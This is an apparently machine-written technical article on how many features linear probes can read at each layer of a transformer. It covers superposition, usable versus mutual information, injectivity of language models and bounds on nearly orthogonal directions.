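# How many features a linear probe can read at each depth of a transformer

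## Features, linear probes and the meanings of capacity

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of an input from the internal activations of a neural network. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and sometimes compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers use linear probes to find the depth at which a property becomes easy to read in a language model, such as whether a text is in French or asks a question. How many properties can be read this way at one layer is a question about the layer's capacity, but researchers use that word in different senses. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven of these senses.

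### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of d numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks read the current list, compute d new numbers and add them to it. The list at a given position after layer L is therefore a running sum:

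activation vector after layer L = embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. The layer state consists of the activation vectors of all token positions at one layer.

The width d is the same at every layer. According to *VASAE* (2026), it is 768 in the 12-layer GPT-2-small and 4,096 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The 18 open models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have widths from 2,880 to 8,192, and the widest has 80 layers.

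Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information this way. They expected the stream's dimensions to be scarce because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. Layers read the stream linearly, apart from a normalisation step that first rescales the vector.

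### Features

A feature is a property of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". From a good representation of this headline, one should be able to learn that it discusses tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic, concerns an event in England and describes a decisive victory. The headline has only a handful of the enormous number m of properties that a text might have. The features that are non-zero on an input are its active features. The number of active features is k, and inputs with small k are sparse.

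If any function counts as a feature, then "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" are three features, and the list is endless. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers two narrower definitions: properties that people can understand, and properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. It uses the second, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular. Researchers have not settled on a definition since, so any count of features depends on a list of candidates or a procedure for generating one.

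### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks without changing the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the literature on its weaknesses.

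The usual procedure starts with a set of inputs and a label for each, such as "French" or "not French". The researcher runs the model on every input, records the activation vector at one layer and one token position, and sets some of the inputs aside. The researcher then fits the weights that best predict the labels on the remaining inputs, with a penalty on large weights. The score is the accuracy on the inputs set aside, and the researcher repeats the procedure at every layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure for the digits and carries of arithmetic problems, fitting 7,744 classifiers for two versions of a model.

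Scoring on held-out inputs matters because activation vectors are long. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 100 prompts, 42 of which the model had responded to with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A probe with 8,192 weights fits 100 training examples perfectly whether or not the activations carry any signal. The study therefore scored each probe only on prompts outside its training set, and repeated the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure the scores that meaningless labels produce. Balanced accuracy (0.5 for guessing) was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses. Part of the larger model's score therefore reflects how ambiguous the prompts are, which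 any competent model would represent.

Even a clean score shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average activation vectors of the two groups at layer 40 and removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other, while removing a random direction left the counts almost unchanged. On Shi and colleagues' six-level scale of claims about features, a successful probe establishes access, but a causal role is a separate level that requires an intervention.

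### Superposition and interference

Probing is easiest to analyse if features combine by addition. On this assumption, which the field calls the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a representation vector aᵢ, and the activation vector x is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the value zᵢ of its feature:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A probe reads feature i along a probe vector bᵢ, which may differ from aᵢ. Its reading is the dot product

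bᵢ · x = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

The first term is the signal, and the remaining sum is interference from other active features. If there are no more features than dimensions, the representation vectors can all be orthogonal, in which case a probe along aᵢ picks up no interference. If there are more features than dimensions, some of the vectors must overlap. A representation is in superposition when it stores features along overlapping directions and some decoder can still recover their values.

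Sparsity reduces interference between features, since an inactive feature contributes nothing to the sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a toy network that compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Its decoder contained a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes much of the interference.

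### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues isolate the role of the ReLU in the smallest possible case. Two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension, and the features' representation vectors are +1 and −1, so the activation is h = z₁ − z₂. It equals +1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are.

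The share of the variance of z₁ that the best linear probe explains, R², is the squared correlation between z₁ and h:

- Var(z₁) = p(1 − p)
- Var(h) = 2p(1 − p)
- Cov(z₁, h) = p(1 − p)
- R² = Cov(z₁, h)² / (Var(z₁) · Var(h)) = 1/2

The best probe is p + h/2. For p = 0.01, it returns 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, although the correct reading in the second case is 0. Making the features rarer does not change the ratio of error to variance, because p cancels. Interference from z₂ becomes less frequent, but so do the occurrences of z₁.

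Now replace the probe with a decoder that cuts off negative values, max(h, 0). It is right in every case except when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Its mean squared error is therefore p², and

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 for p = 0.1, 0.99 for p = 0.01 and 0.999 for p = 0.001. By symmetry, max(−h, 0) gives the same values for the second feature. A layer can therefore hold two features almost perfectly while a linear probe recovers half of each, so a poor linear score does not show that a feature is absent.

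Whether a linear probe fails in this example depends on the scoring. The features take only the values 0 and 1, so a probe with a threshold at h = 1/2 detects the first one exactly as well as the ReLU decoder does. The probe fails only when it is scored on recovering the feature's value. Other features cannot be detected reliably with a single threshold. For example, "exactly one of the two is active" is true at h = +1 and h = −1 and false at 0. Its covariance with h is zero, so a linear probe explains none of its variance, and any single threshold either misses at least half of its occurrences or flags every input. The absolute value of h gives this feature without error.

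Gaps of this kind appear in trained models, though not in every case. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports probes that predict, before a model begins its answer, whether it will succeed. For GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But when the target was a continuous success rate, the non-linear probe lost more accuracy at high reasoning than the linear one. Researchers mostly use linear probes because a flexible probe may solve the task by itself, in which case its score is weak evidence about the layer. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) makes this argument. Its non-linear probes were more accurate overall, but their accuracy rose and fell across layers in the same pattern as that of the linear probes.

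### Three senses of "independent features"

Anyone who sets out to count separate features has to decide when two features are separate. Three tests are in use:

- **Statistical independence.** The value of one feature gives no information about the value of another. This is a fact about the texts, whatever the model.
- **Linear independence.** No representation vector is a weighted sum of the others. A layer of width d has room for at most d such vectors.
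- **Joint recovery.** One set of probe vectors returns every feature's value to within a tolerance ε on every input under consideration: |bᵢ · x − zᵢ| < ε for all i. This is the criterion that Garg and colleagues use.

The one-dimensional example passes the first test because the values are independent. It fails the second because −1 is a multiple of +1, and the third because h = 0 both when neither feature is present and when both are, so no decoder of any kind can keep its error below 1/2 on every input.

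The second and third tests can hold without the first. Garg and colleagues illustrate exact recovery with representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" that are not at right angles. For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), so that x = (z_cat + z_happy, z_happy). The probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) return both values exactly. They still do so if the two values are statistically dependent, as they would be if happy texts mentioned cats more often than sad ones.

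Linear independence is not enough for recovery once the activations contain any error. If a_happy becomes (1, 0.01), the two vectors remain linearly independent, but the probe for "cat" must now be (1, −100). An error of 0.01 in the second coordinate then shifts the probe's reading by 1, the full value of the feature. Activations in a trained model vary in ways that no list of features fully accounts for, so such errors are to be expected.

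Recovery can also succeed where both other tests fail. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that correlated features can outnumber dimensions and still all be linearly readable, provided their values vary together along no more than d directions. Suppose that each headline concerns at most one sport, and take the features "tennis", "golf" and "tennis or golf", with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third value is the sum of the first two, so

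x = (2z_tennis + z_golf, z_tennis + 2z_golf)

and the probe vectors (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3) recover all three values exactly from two dimensions. Interference here helps the reading, because the features that overlap are the ones that occur together. The example is also a warning about counting: three probes succeed, but only two numbers are free to vary. At the extreme, as Peng and colleagues note, no method can disentangle two features that always occur together in the data.

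For features without such correlations, recovering more values than there are dimensions requires sparsity and an error tolerance above zero. The required width grows roughly as the square of k.

### Quantities that go by the name of capacity

The table gives six quantities used in later estimates. The last column gives their values for the one-dimensional layer above, where h is −1, 0 or +1.

| Quantity | What it counts | For h = z₁ − z₂ |
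|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal directions | Directions that fit into d dimensions with every pairwise overlap below a chosen limit | 1 |
| Linearly recoverable values | Features whose values one set of linear probes returns within a tolerance | 0, if each probe must explain more than half the variance |
| Separable labellings | Ways of sorting given activation vectors into two classes that a weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce | 6 of the 8 labellings of the three points |
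| Effective dimension | Directions, or local degrees of freedom, along which the activations vary | 1 |
| Dictionary entries in use | Learned directions that a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, activates on some input | 2, if it finds both directions |
| Bits | The base-2 logarithm of the number of states that can be told apart, whether or not a linear probe can use them | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 |

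## Information a layer contains and information a linear probe can use

To tell whether a feature is absent or a linear probe just cannot read it, we need to measure both how much information the activations contain about the feature and how much of that information a given kind of probe can extract. Both can be expressed in bits using information theory.

### Mutual information and depth

The entropy of a feature Y measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the activations:

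H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of inputs on which the feature has the value y. A yes-or-no feature that is true of half of all texts has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is true of 1 per cent of texts has 0.08 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

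I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between a layer's activations X and a feature Y is 0 if X and Y are independent, and equals the feature's entropy H(Y) if X determines Y. The definition puts no limit on the computation needed to get from X to Y.

Let S₁ be the layer state after some layer and S₂ the state after the next one. The second layer computes S₂ from S₁ by a fixed rule, so the data processing inequality applies:

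I(S₂; Y) ≤ I(S₁; Y)

Anyone who has S₁ can compute S₂ and then use the best method for predicting Y from S₂, so the best prediction from S₁ is at least as good as the best prediction from S₂. Information about the input therefore cannot increase from one layer state to the next.

This holds for all token positions taken together, but a probe usually reads a single activation vector, and attention can bring information into that vector from other positions. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give the example of the word "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". The embedding of "love" contains nothing about the other words, so a probe on it can only predict the word's role from how the word is usually used. After an attention block adds information about the rest of the sentence,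 the vector at the same position can contain the word's role in that sentence.

In models that generate text from left to right, a position receives information only from itself and from earlier positions. Nothing about "is blind" ever reaches the vector at "love". Only the last position can receive information about the whole text, which is why Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, place their probes there. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) separates what a representation contains about the current token from what it adds about the preceding one:

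I(X; current, preceding) = I(X; current) + I(X; preceding | current)

Across 47 models, better performance went with a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about its local context.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. For a reader without the key it is useless. Their definition therefore names the reader. Let V be a class of predictors, each of which turns an activation vector x into a probability f[x](y) for every value y of the feature. Then

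H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means the predictor receives no activations. The class V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that the usable information I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals the mutual information.

For a linear probe of a yes-or-no feature, V is the set of logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum into a probability. To estimate usable information, a researcher fits such a probe, measures its average log loss on held-out inputs and subtracts this from the entropy of the feature. If V instead contains Gaussian predictions of fixed variance whose mean is a linear function of x, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the feature, so the R² of 1/2 in the one-dimensional example above also measures usable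 information. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple classes the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate for vectors as long as those in a transformer.

Computation can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. For example, decryption is deterministic and adds no information to a message, but it increases the information available to someone who can read only plain text.

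### The exclusive-or example

The smallest case of this kind needs two random bits, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. A layer stores them on separate axes and leaves a third axis empty:

x = (z₁, z₂, 0)

The feature Y is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its entropy is 1 bit. Since x determines Y, the mutual information between x and Y is also 1 bit.

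A linear probe gives each input a score s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b. The two inputs with Y = 1 receive the scores w₁ + b and w₂ + b, and the two with Y = 0 receive b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs have the same average for any choice of weights. Because the logistic loss is convex, reducing the loss on one input raises the total loss on the others by at least as much. No probe can therefore do better than always predicting 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit per input. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

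Suppose that the MLP of a later layer computes

z₁ + z₂ − 2 max(z₁ + z₂ − 1, 0)

This equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, which is the exclusive-or. The layer adds the result on the third axis, so x becomes (z₁, z₂, Y). A probe that reads only this axis can bring its loss as close to 0 as desired by increasing its weight, so usable information rises to 1 bit. Mutual information stays at 1 bit because the new coordinate is a function of the other two.

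A still later layer can reverse the change by writing the negative of Y on the third axis. Usable information then returns to 0, but z₁ and z₂ still determine the answer, so a falling probe score is not evidence of lost information.

A probe on the original layer that flags every input with z₁ + z₂ > 1/2 is right on three of the four inputs. Its accuracy is therefore 75 per cent, even though the layer has 0 bits of usable information about the feature. The log loss on the one confident mistake cancels the gains on the other three inputs. Profiles in accuracy and in bits can therefore have different shapes.

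### Alain and Bengio's image networks

Alain and Bengio introduced layer-by-layer probing because a layer can contain information that a linear classifier can't use. The layers of an image classifier cannot add information about the image, yet the last layer is a linear classifier that succeeds where a linear classifier on the pixels fails. Their probes predicted the same categories as the network.

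In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe error was 0.99 on the pixels, 0.94 after the first of 16 residual blocks and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Later probes had more input to work with, because the probes received one number per channel and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048. But wider input does not explain the whole trend, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each. Inception v3, another photograph classifier, showed a similarly smooth improvement when each probe read 1,000 randomly chosen activations.

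In a small network for handwritten digits, a linear probe's error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the randomly initialised layers even before any training, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Some of the rise in linear separability therefore needs no learning, since a random non-linear transformation can make classes easier to separate.

Alain and Bengio attribute the rest to the training objective. The loss acts directly on the last layer, which has to make the categories linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They had no explanation for why separability grew so steadily from layer to layer. A language model's last layer also has to make its categories linearly separable, but those categories are the possible next tokens. Their explanation therefore gives no reason to expect a probe for sentiment or grammatical role to keep improving up to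 the last layer.

### Profiles in language models

Many features become easier to read in the first part of a language model and then stay readable. Raimondi and Gabbrielli labelled 1,128 questions with six levels of cognitive demand, from recalling a fact to creating something new, and probed four models with 32 to 36 layers. In the earliest layers, accuracy was already well above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing, because the wording of a question partly reveals its level. Accuracy reached 90 per cent at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 in two Llama-family models and layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B, and remained stable afterwards. Jalal-Kamali's probe for clarifying questions, described above, reached its plateau only at layer 36.

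A linear probe can read sentiment at even shallower layers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tests this in four diffusion language models, which generate text by revising it over repeated passes. In the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 88.5 and 86.4 per cent at layer 0 and more than 97 per cent in the upper layers. In SEDD, one of the smaller models, the probe's score fell from 81.5 per cent at layer 0 to 77.8 at layer 4, then rose to 82.1 by layer 8.

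Other profiles peak before the final layer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) probes whether a mathematical problem is solvable. In most of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models it tests, the score peaked in the middle-to-late layers (layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example) and then levelled off or fell slightly. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers a large multilingual benchmark and finds the best depth at around 70 per cent for Qwen3 models and near 50 per cent for Llama3 and Gemma3. Probing the best layer and component instead of the final residual stream improved results by up to 4 percentage points. The output of each layer's second normalisation step consistently gave better results than the residual stream. Normalisation only rescales an existing vector, so it cannot have added information and must have made some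 of the information already there easier to use.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another pattern across depth on tasks from the same family of benchmarks. Classification scores rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top. They mostly peaked in the last few layers, but not consistently in the final one. Retrieval and sentence similarity scores also fell and then recovered. Reranking scores barely changed with depth, and clustering scores rose unevenly. Both studies found that the final layer is often not the best one, but they differ on whether scores peak or dip in the middle of the network.

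Even within one model, how readability changes with depth depends on the feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probes five properties in Qwen3-1.7B. Whether a question falls before or after a cutoff date was readable from the early layers onward. The difference between refusing and answering wrongly became steadily clearer up to the deepest block. Probes read whether the answer would be correct best in the middle of the network, although much of the apparent signal on one subset of questions disappeared when compared with simple features of the prompt. For correctness on obscure questions, almost every layer was within one standard deviation of the best one.

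The location of a peak can therefore mean very little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, used small neural networks as probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The best layer was between 14 and 17 on three natural-language datasets. It was layer 28 on a synthetic dataset, but several layers there reached the maximum score of 1.000, so the choice among them was arbitrary.

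### Late falls

Fewer studies report layer-by-layer results in bits. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures how much usable information Llama models carry about facts in their context. The amount rose through a range of intermediate layers, then levelled off or fell, and was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the final one.

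*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows a possible cause of such a fall. Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, for parts of speech and found that usable information declined in later layers. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can often label a word correctly just by identifying it. To control for this, they gave one probe the word's embedding alone and another the embedding together with the later layer's activation vector, and compared their losses. The information that the embedding did not already supply persisted much deeper into the network, while the part that depends on the word's identity declined.

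Conditioning on the embedding did not change the results for named entities or sentiment. In ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer, the usable information about grammatical relations fell from 0.99 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.81 in the second by the ordinary method, and from 1.00 to 0.87 by the conditional one. Some of the decline in what a linear probe can use therefore remains even after accounting for word identity.

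Some researchers describe similar falls as losses of mutual information. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) reports that the estimated information between a layer's hidden state and the correct output peaks before the last layers, and attributes the later decline to memorisation. *TELL-TALE* (2025) estimates mutual information with a trained classifier, finds pronounced drops at several layers of large models, and shows that removing selected layers raises the estimate at the next one. But a classifier can only establish a lower bound, so its score may fall because the information has gone or because the classifier can no longer extract it.

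### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues take the lower bound as their starting point. The average log loss of a probe q can be split into two parts:

loss(q) = H(Y | X) + average divergence of q's probabilities from the true ones

The divergence is never negative, so

H(Y) − loss(q) ≤ I(X; Y)

If the purpose of probing is to measure how much information the activations contain, the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest answer, so there is no reason to prefer a linear one. It also does not matter if a flexible probe learns the task by itself, because mutual information is the same whether the probe extracts a feature or computes it.

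Pimentel and colleagues also accept that if no two sentences produce the same representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because one can in principle recover the sentence from it. A perfect probe would then measure a property of the language, and its result would be the same for every model and every layer.

Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They trained 50 multilayer probes for each estimate on multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads a text in both directions, and compared the results with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which BERT's activations left 0.23 unexplained and fastText vectors left 0.39. In Basque, BERT's activations left 0.06 bits more unexplained than fastText vectors. An ideal probe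 could not do worse with BERT, because BERT's representation determines the word and hence its fastText vector. The real probes had not learned the necessary computation from a finite set of examples. Context made more difference for grammatical relations, but even in English the gain over fastText was only 0.55 of 4.48 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject measuring mutual information as the goal of probing. If every sentence were assigned its own arbitrary whole number, that number would have the same mutual information with every property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but nobody would call the two equally useful. Mutual information therefore cannot show what a network's computation achieves, and a plot of it against depth would be a flat line. On this view, the restriction on the probe helps define what is being measured. Pimentel and colleagues had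 already conceded that a network might make information easier to extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease. Other proposals include control tasks and the description length of the probe.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measure usable information and argue that a probe should have the same form as the component whose access it is meant to measure. For the final layer, this means a linear probe. For information about sentence structure, they chose a probe shaped like an attention head, since attention heads are the only components that combine several positions. They plot mutual information as a constant 31.2 bits per English sentence. Usable information is lower and varies with depth, peaking at 28.0 bits in layer 7 of BERT and 25.5 bits in layer 9 of RoBERTa. The probe could not extract comparable amounts from an untrained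 network of the same design. None of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled the sentence's grammatical tree, so even a probe of the right form measures only what a component could extract, which may be more than it does extract.

### Distinct texts, distinct activations

The 2020 argument assumed that no two sentences share a representation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this assumption for transformers that generate text from left to right. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their activation vectors at the last token is a function of the model's weights. If all the model's components are real-analytic (smooth enough to equal their own power series locally), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The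 paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two texts. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability 1, and ordinary gradient descent does not move them into it. Since there are finitely many texts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) attributes this growth to the increasing length of the vectors and finds that separation stays roughly stable across layers after rescaling.

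The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded activations to 8 bits, but he found a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Neither experiment covered every possible text, and the separation von Strauss estimated between the hardest pairs shrank as texts became longer.

To show that the information is recoverable, Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a text from the activation vectors at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small. They conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails.

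This conclusion does not mean that a linear probe can read a given feature. The algorithm can use the whole model and test one candidate after another, while a probe has to place all texts with the feature on one side of a single boundary. Two texts whose activations differ by 0.001 are distinct, but the theorem does not guarantee that the French texts fall on one side of a boundary. The exclusive-or layer is also injective, because its four inputs have four different activation vectors, yet a linear probe gets 0 bits from it.

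With exact arithmetic, the map from text to the last activation vector is injective, so that vector determines every property that is a function of the text. In the models tested, distinct texts already had distinct vectors after the first layer. A count of all the features a layer contains would therefore include every such function and would not change with depth. A count can differ between layers only if it specifies how features are read and with what error.

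## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a layer

A probe that reads a feature along its own representation vector picks up interference from every other active feature whose vector overlaps with it. One way to estimate a layer's capacity is therefore to count the number m of directions that fit in d dimensions when no two overlap by more than a tolerance ε. The overlap of two unit vectors u and v is the absolute value of their dot product, |u · v|.

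### From d directions to exponentially many

If the nonzero vectors w₁, …, wₘ are exactly orthogonal, they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose that c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ = 0. Taking the dot product of both sides with wⱼ leaves cⱼ‖wⱼ‖² = 0, so cⱼ = 0 for every j. A layer with d dimensions therefore fits at most d exactly orthogonal directions.

The proof fails if the vectors may overlap slightly, because the other terms no longer vanish. We can use random vectors to estimate how many more then fit. Let u be a fixed unit vector and v a unit vector chosen uniformly at random. Since all directions are equally likely, we can rotate the axes until u is the first one, which makes u · v the first coordinate of v. The squares of the d coordinates of v add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore 1/√d.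 For d = 4,096 this is 0.0156, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees.

Much larger overlaps are rare. A standard tail bound for random directions is

P(|u · v| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

Among m random directions there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual pairs, and this sum is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). If

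m = exp(dε²/4)

the last expression equals 1. The probability of a bad pair is then below 1, so at least one set of m directions has no bad pair. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, derives the same exponential growth with unspecified constants. He stresses that the result counts the directions available at a given tolerance and does not prove that a trained model uses them.

For d = 4,096, the formula gives 28,000 directions at a tolerance of 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.2, because doubling the tolerance quadruples the exponent. The formula is a lower bound, and it is very weak at small tolerances. At 0.05 it gives 13, although 4,096 directions fit with no overlap.

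Work on superposition more often cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. According to this lemma, a linear map can take any m points into a space whose dimension is proportional to ln(m)/δ² while changing every squared distance by at most a fraction δ. To get nearly orthogonal directions from it, start with m exactly orthogonal vectors in a space large enough to hold them, and include the origin among the points. The distances to the origin keep the vectors' lengths close to 1. The distances between the vectors then fix their dot products, since

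u · v = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²) / 2

After the vectors are rescaled to length 1, no two overlap by more than 2δ/(1 − δ). The number of vectors that fit is again exponential in dε². Svozil warns against multiplying this number by the count from the union bound, since both describe the same property of high-dimensional space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) uses the lemma for ordinary features and proves a similar result, with a smaller exponent, for features that each occupy several dimensions.

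### Lower bounds on the worst overlap

The Welch bound limits how small the worst overlap can be once there are more directions than dimensions. Arrange all the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ in an m × m matrix. Its diagonal consists of m ones, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are non-zero, because the vectors lie in d dimensions. For a fixed total, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when the d values are equal, which gives d(m/d)² = m²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining entries gives

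largest overlap² ≥ average overlap² ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Among any million directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least 0.0156. Adding more directions barely raises this bound, which approaches 1/√d, or 0.015625, as the number of directions grows.

The Welch bound flattens out because it concerns the average squared overlap between directions. Random directions have an average of 1/d, so a million of them come very close to the minimum, but their worst pair is much further from it. The union bound guarantees a million directions in 4,096 dimensions only at a tolerance of about 0.12, more than seven times the Welch value.

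Other results narrow this gap only a little. Welch published a family of bounds in 1974, which *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere* (2016) sharpens for real vectors. According to *Coherence Optimization and Best Complex Antipodal Spherical Codes* (2014), no arrangement of very many vectors reaches the simple Welch bound, and other bounds become tighter. Under one of these, which also appears in *Two are better than one* (2011), the worst overlap is at least 1 − 2m^(−1/(d−1)). For d = 4,096 this is negative until m exceeds 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, so it does not constrain any realistic number of features.

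A ceiling on the number of directions comes from *A remark on covering* (2013):

m ≤ exp(C d ε² ln(2/ε))

This holds for tolerances from about 1/√(2d) to 1/2, with some constant C. The exponent for the best possible arrangement is therefore larger than the one for random directions by at most a factor of a constant times ln(2/ε). At a tolerance of 0.0645, ln(2/ε) is 3.4. The number of directions therefore does grow exponentially, but we can't calculate it for a particular model from this result without a value for C.

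### Guha's estimate for trained models

To get a number for a trained model, we have to choose a tolerance, ε. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates it from the token embeddings. He first computes the cosine similarity (the dot product after rescaling to length 1) of every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. In many models, most similarities are close to 0, with a longer positive tail that contains variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and words with related meanings. Guha sets ε to the mean similarity plus two standard deviations, which he describes as a heuristic for separating accidental overlaps from meaningful ones.

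The 45 models in the study fall into two classes, 14 with ε above 0.2 and 31 with ε below 0.1. The high-ε models tend to be narrower, and their average similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so their embeddings all point in broadly the same direction. Nearly all of them use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token. Guha leaves them out of the capacity estimates because the formula gives meaningless values for them, such as 2 × 10²⁰ directions for a width of 2,048.

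Part of this division may reflect how Guha measures similarity. He doesn't subtract the average embedding first, so a component common to all tokens raises every similarity. A high ε therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rest of the embeddings overlap. A linear probe can cancel the common component by adding a constant to its weighted sum.

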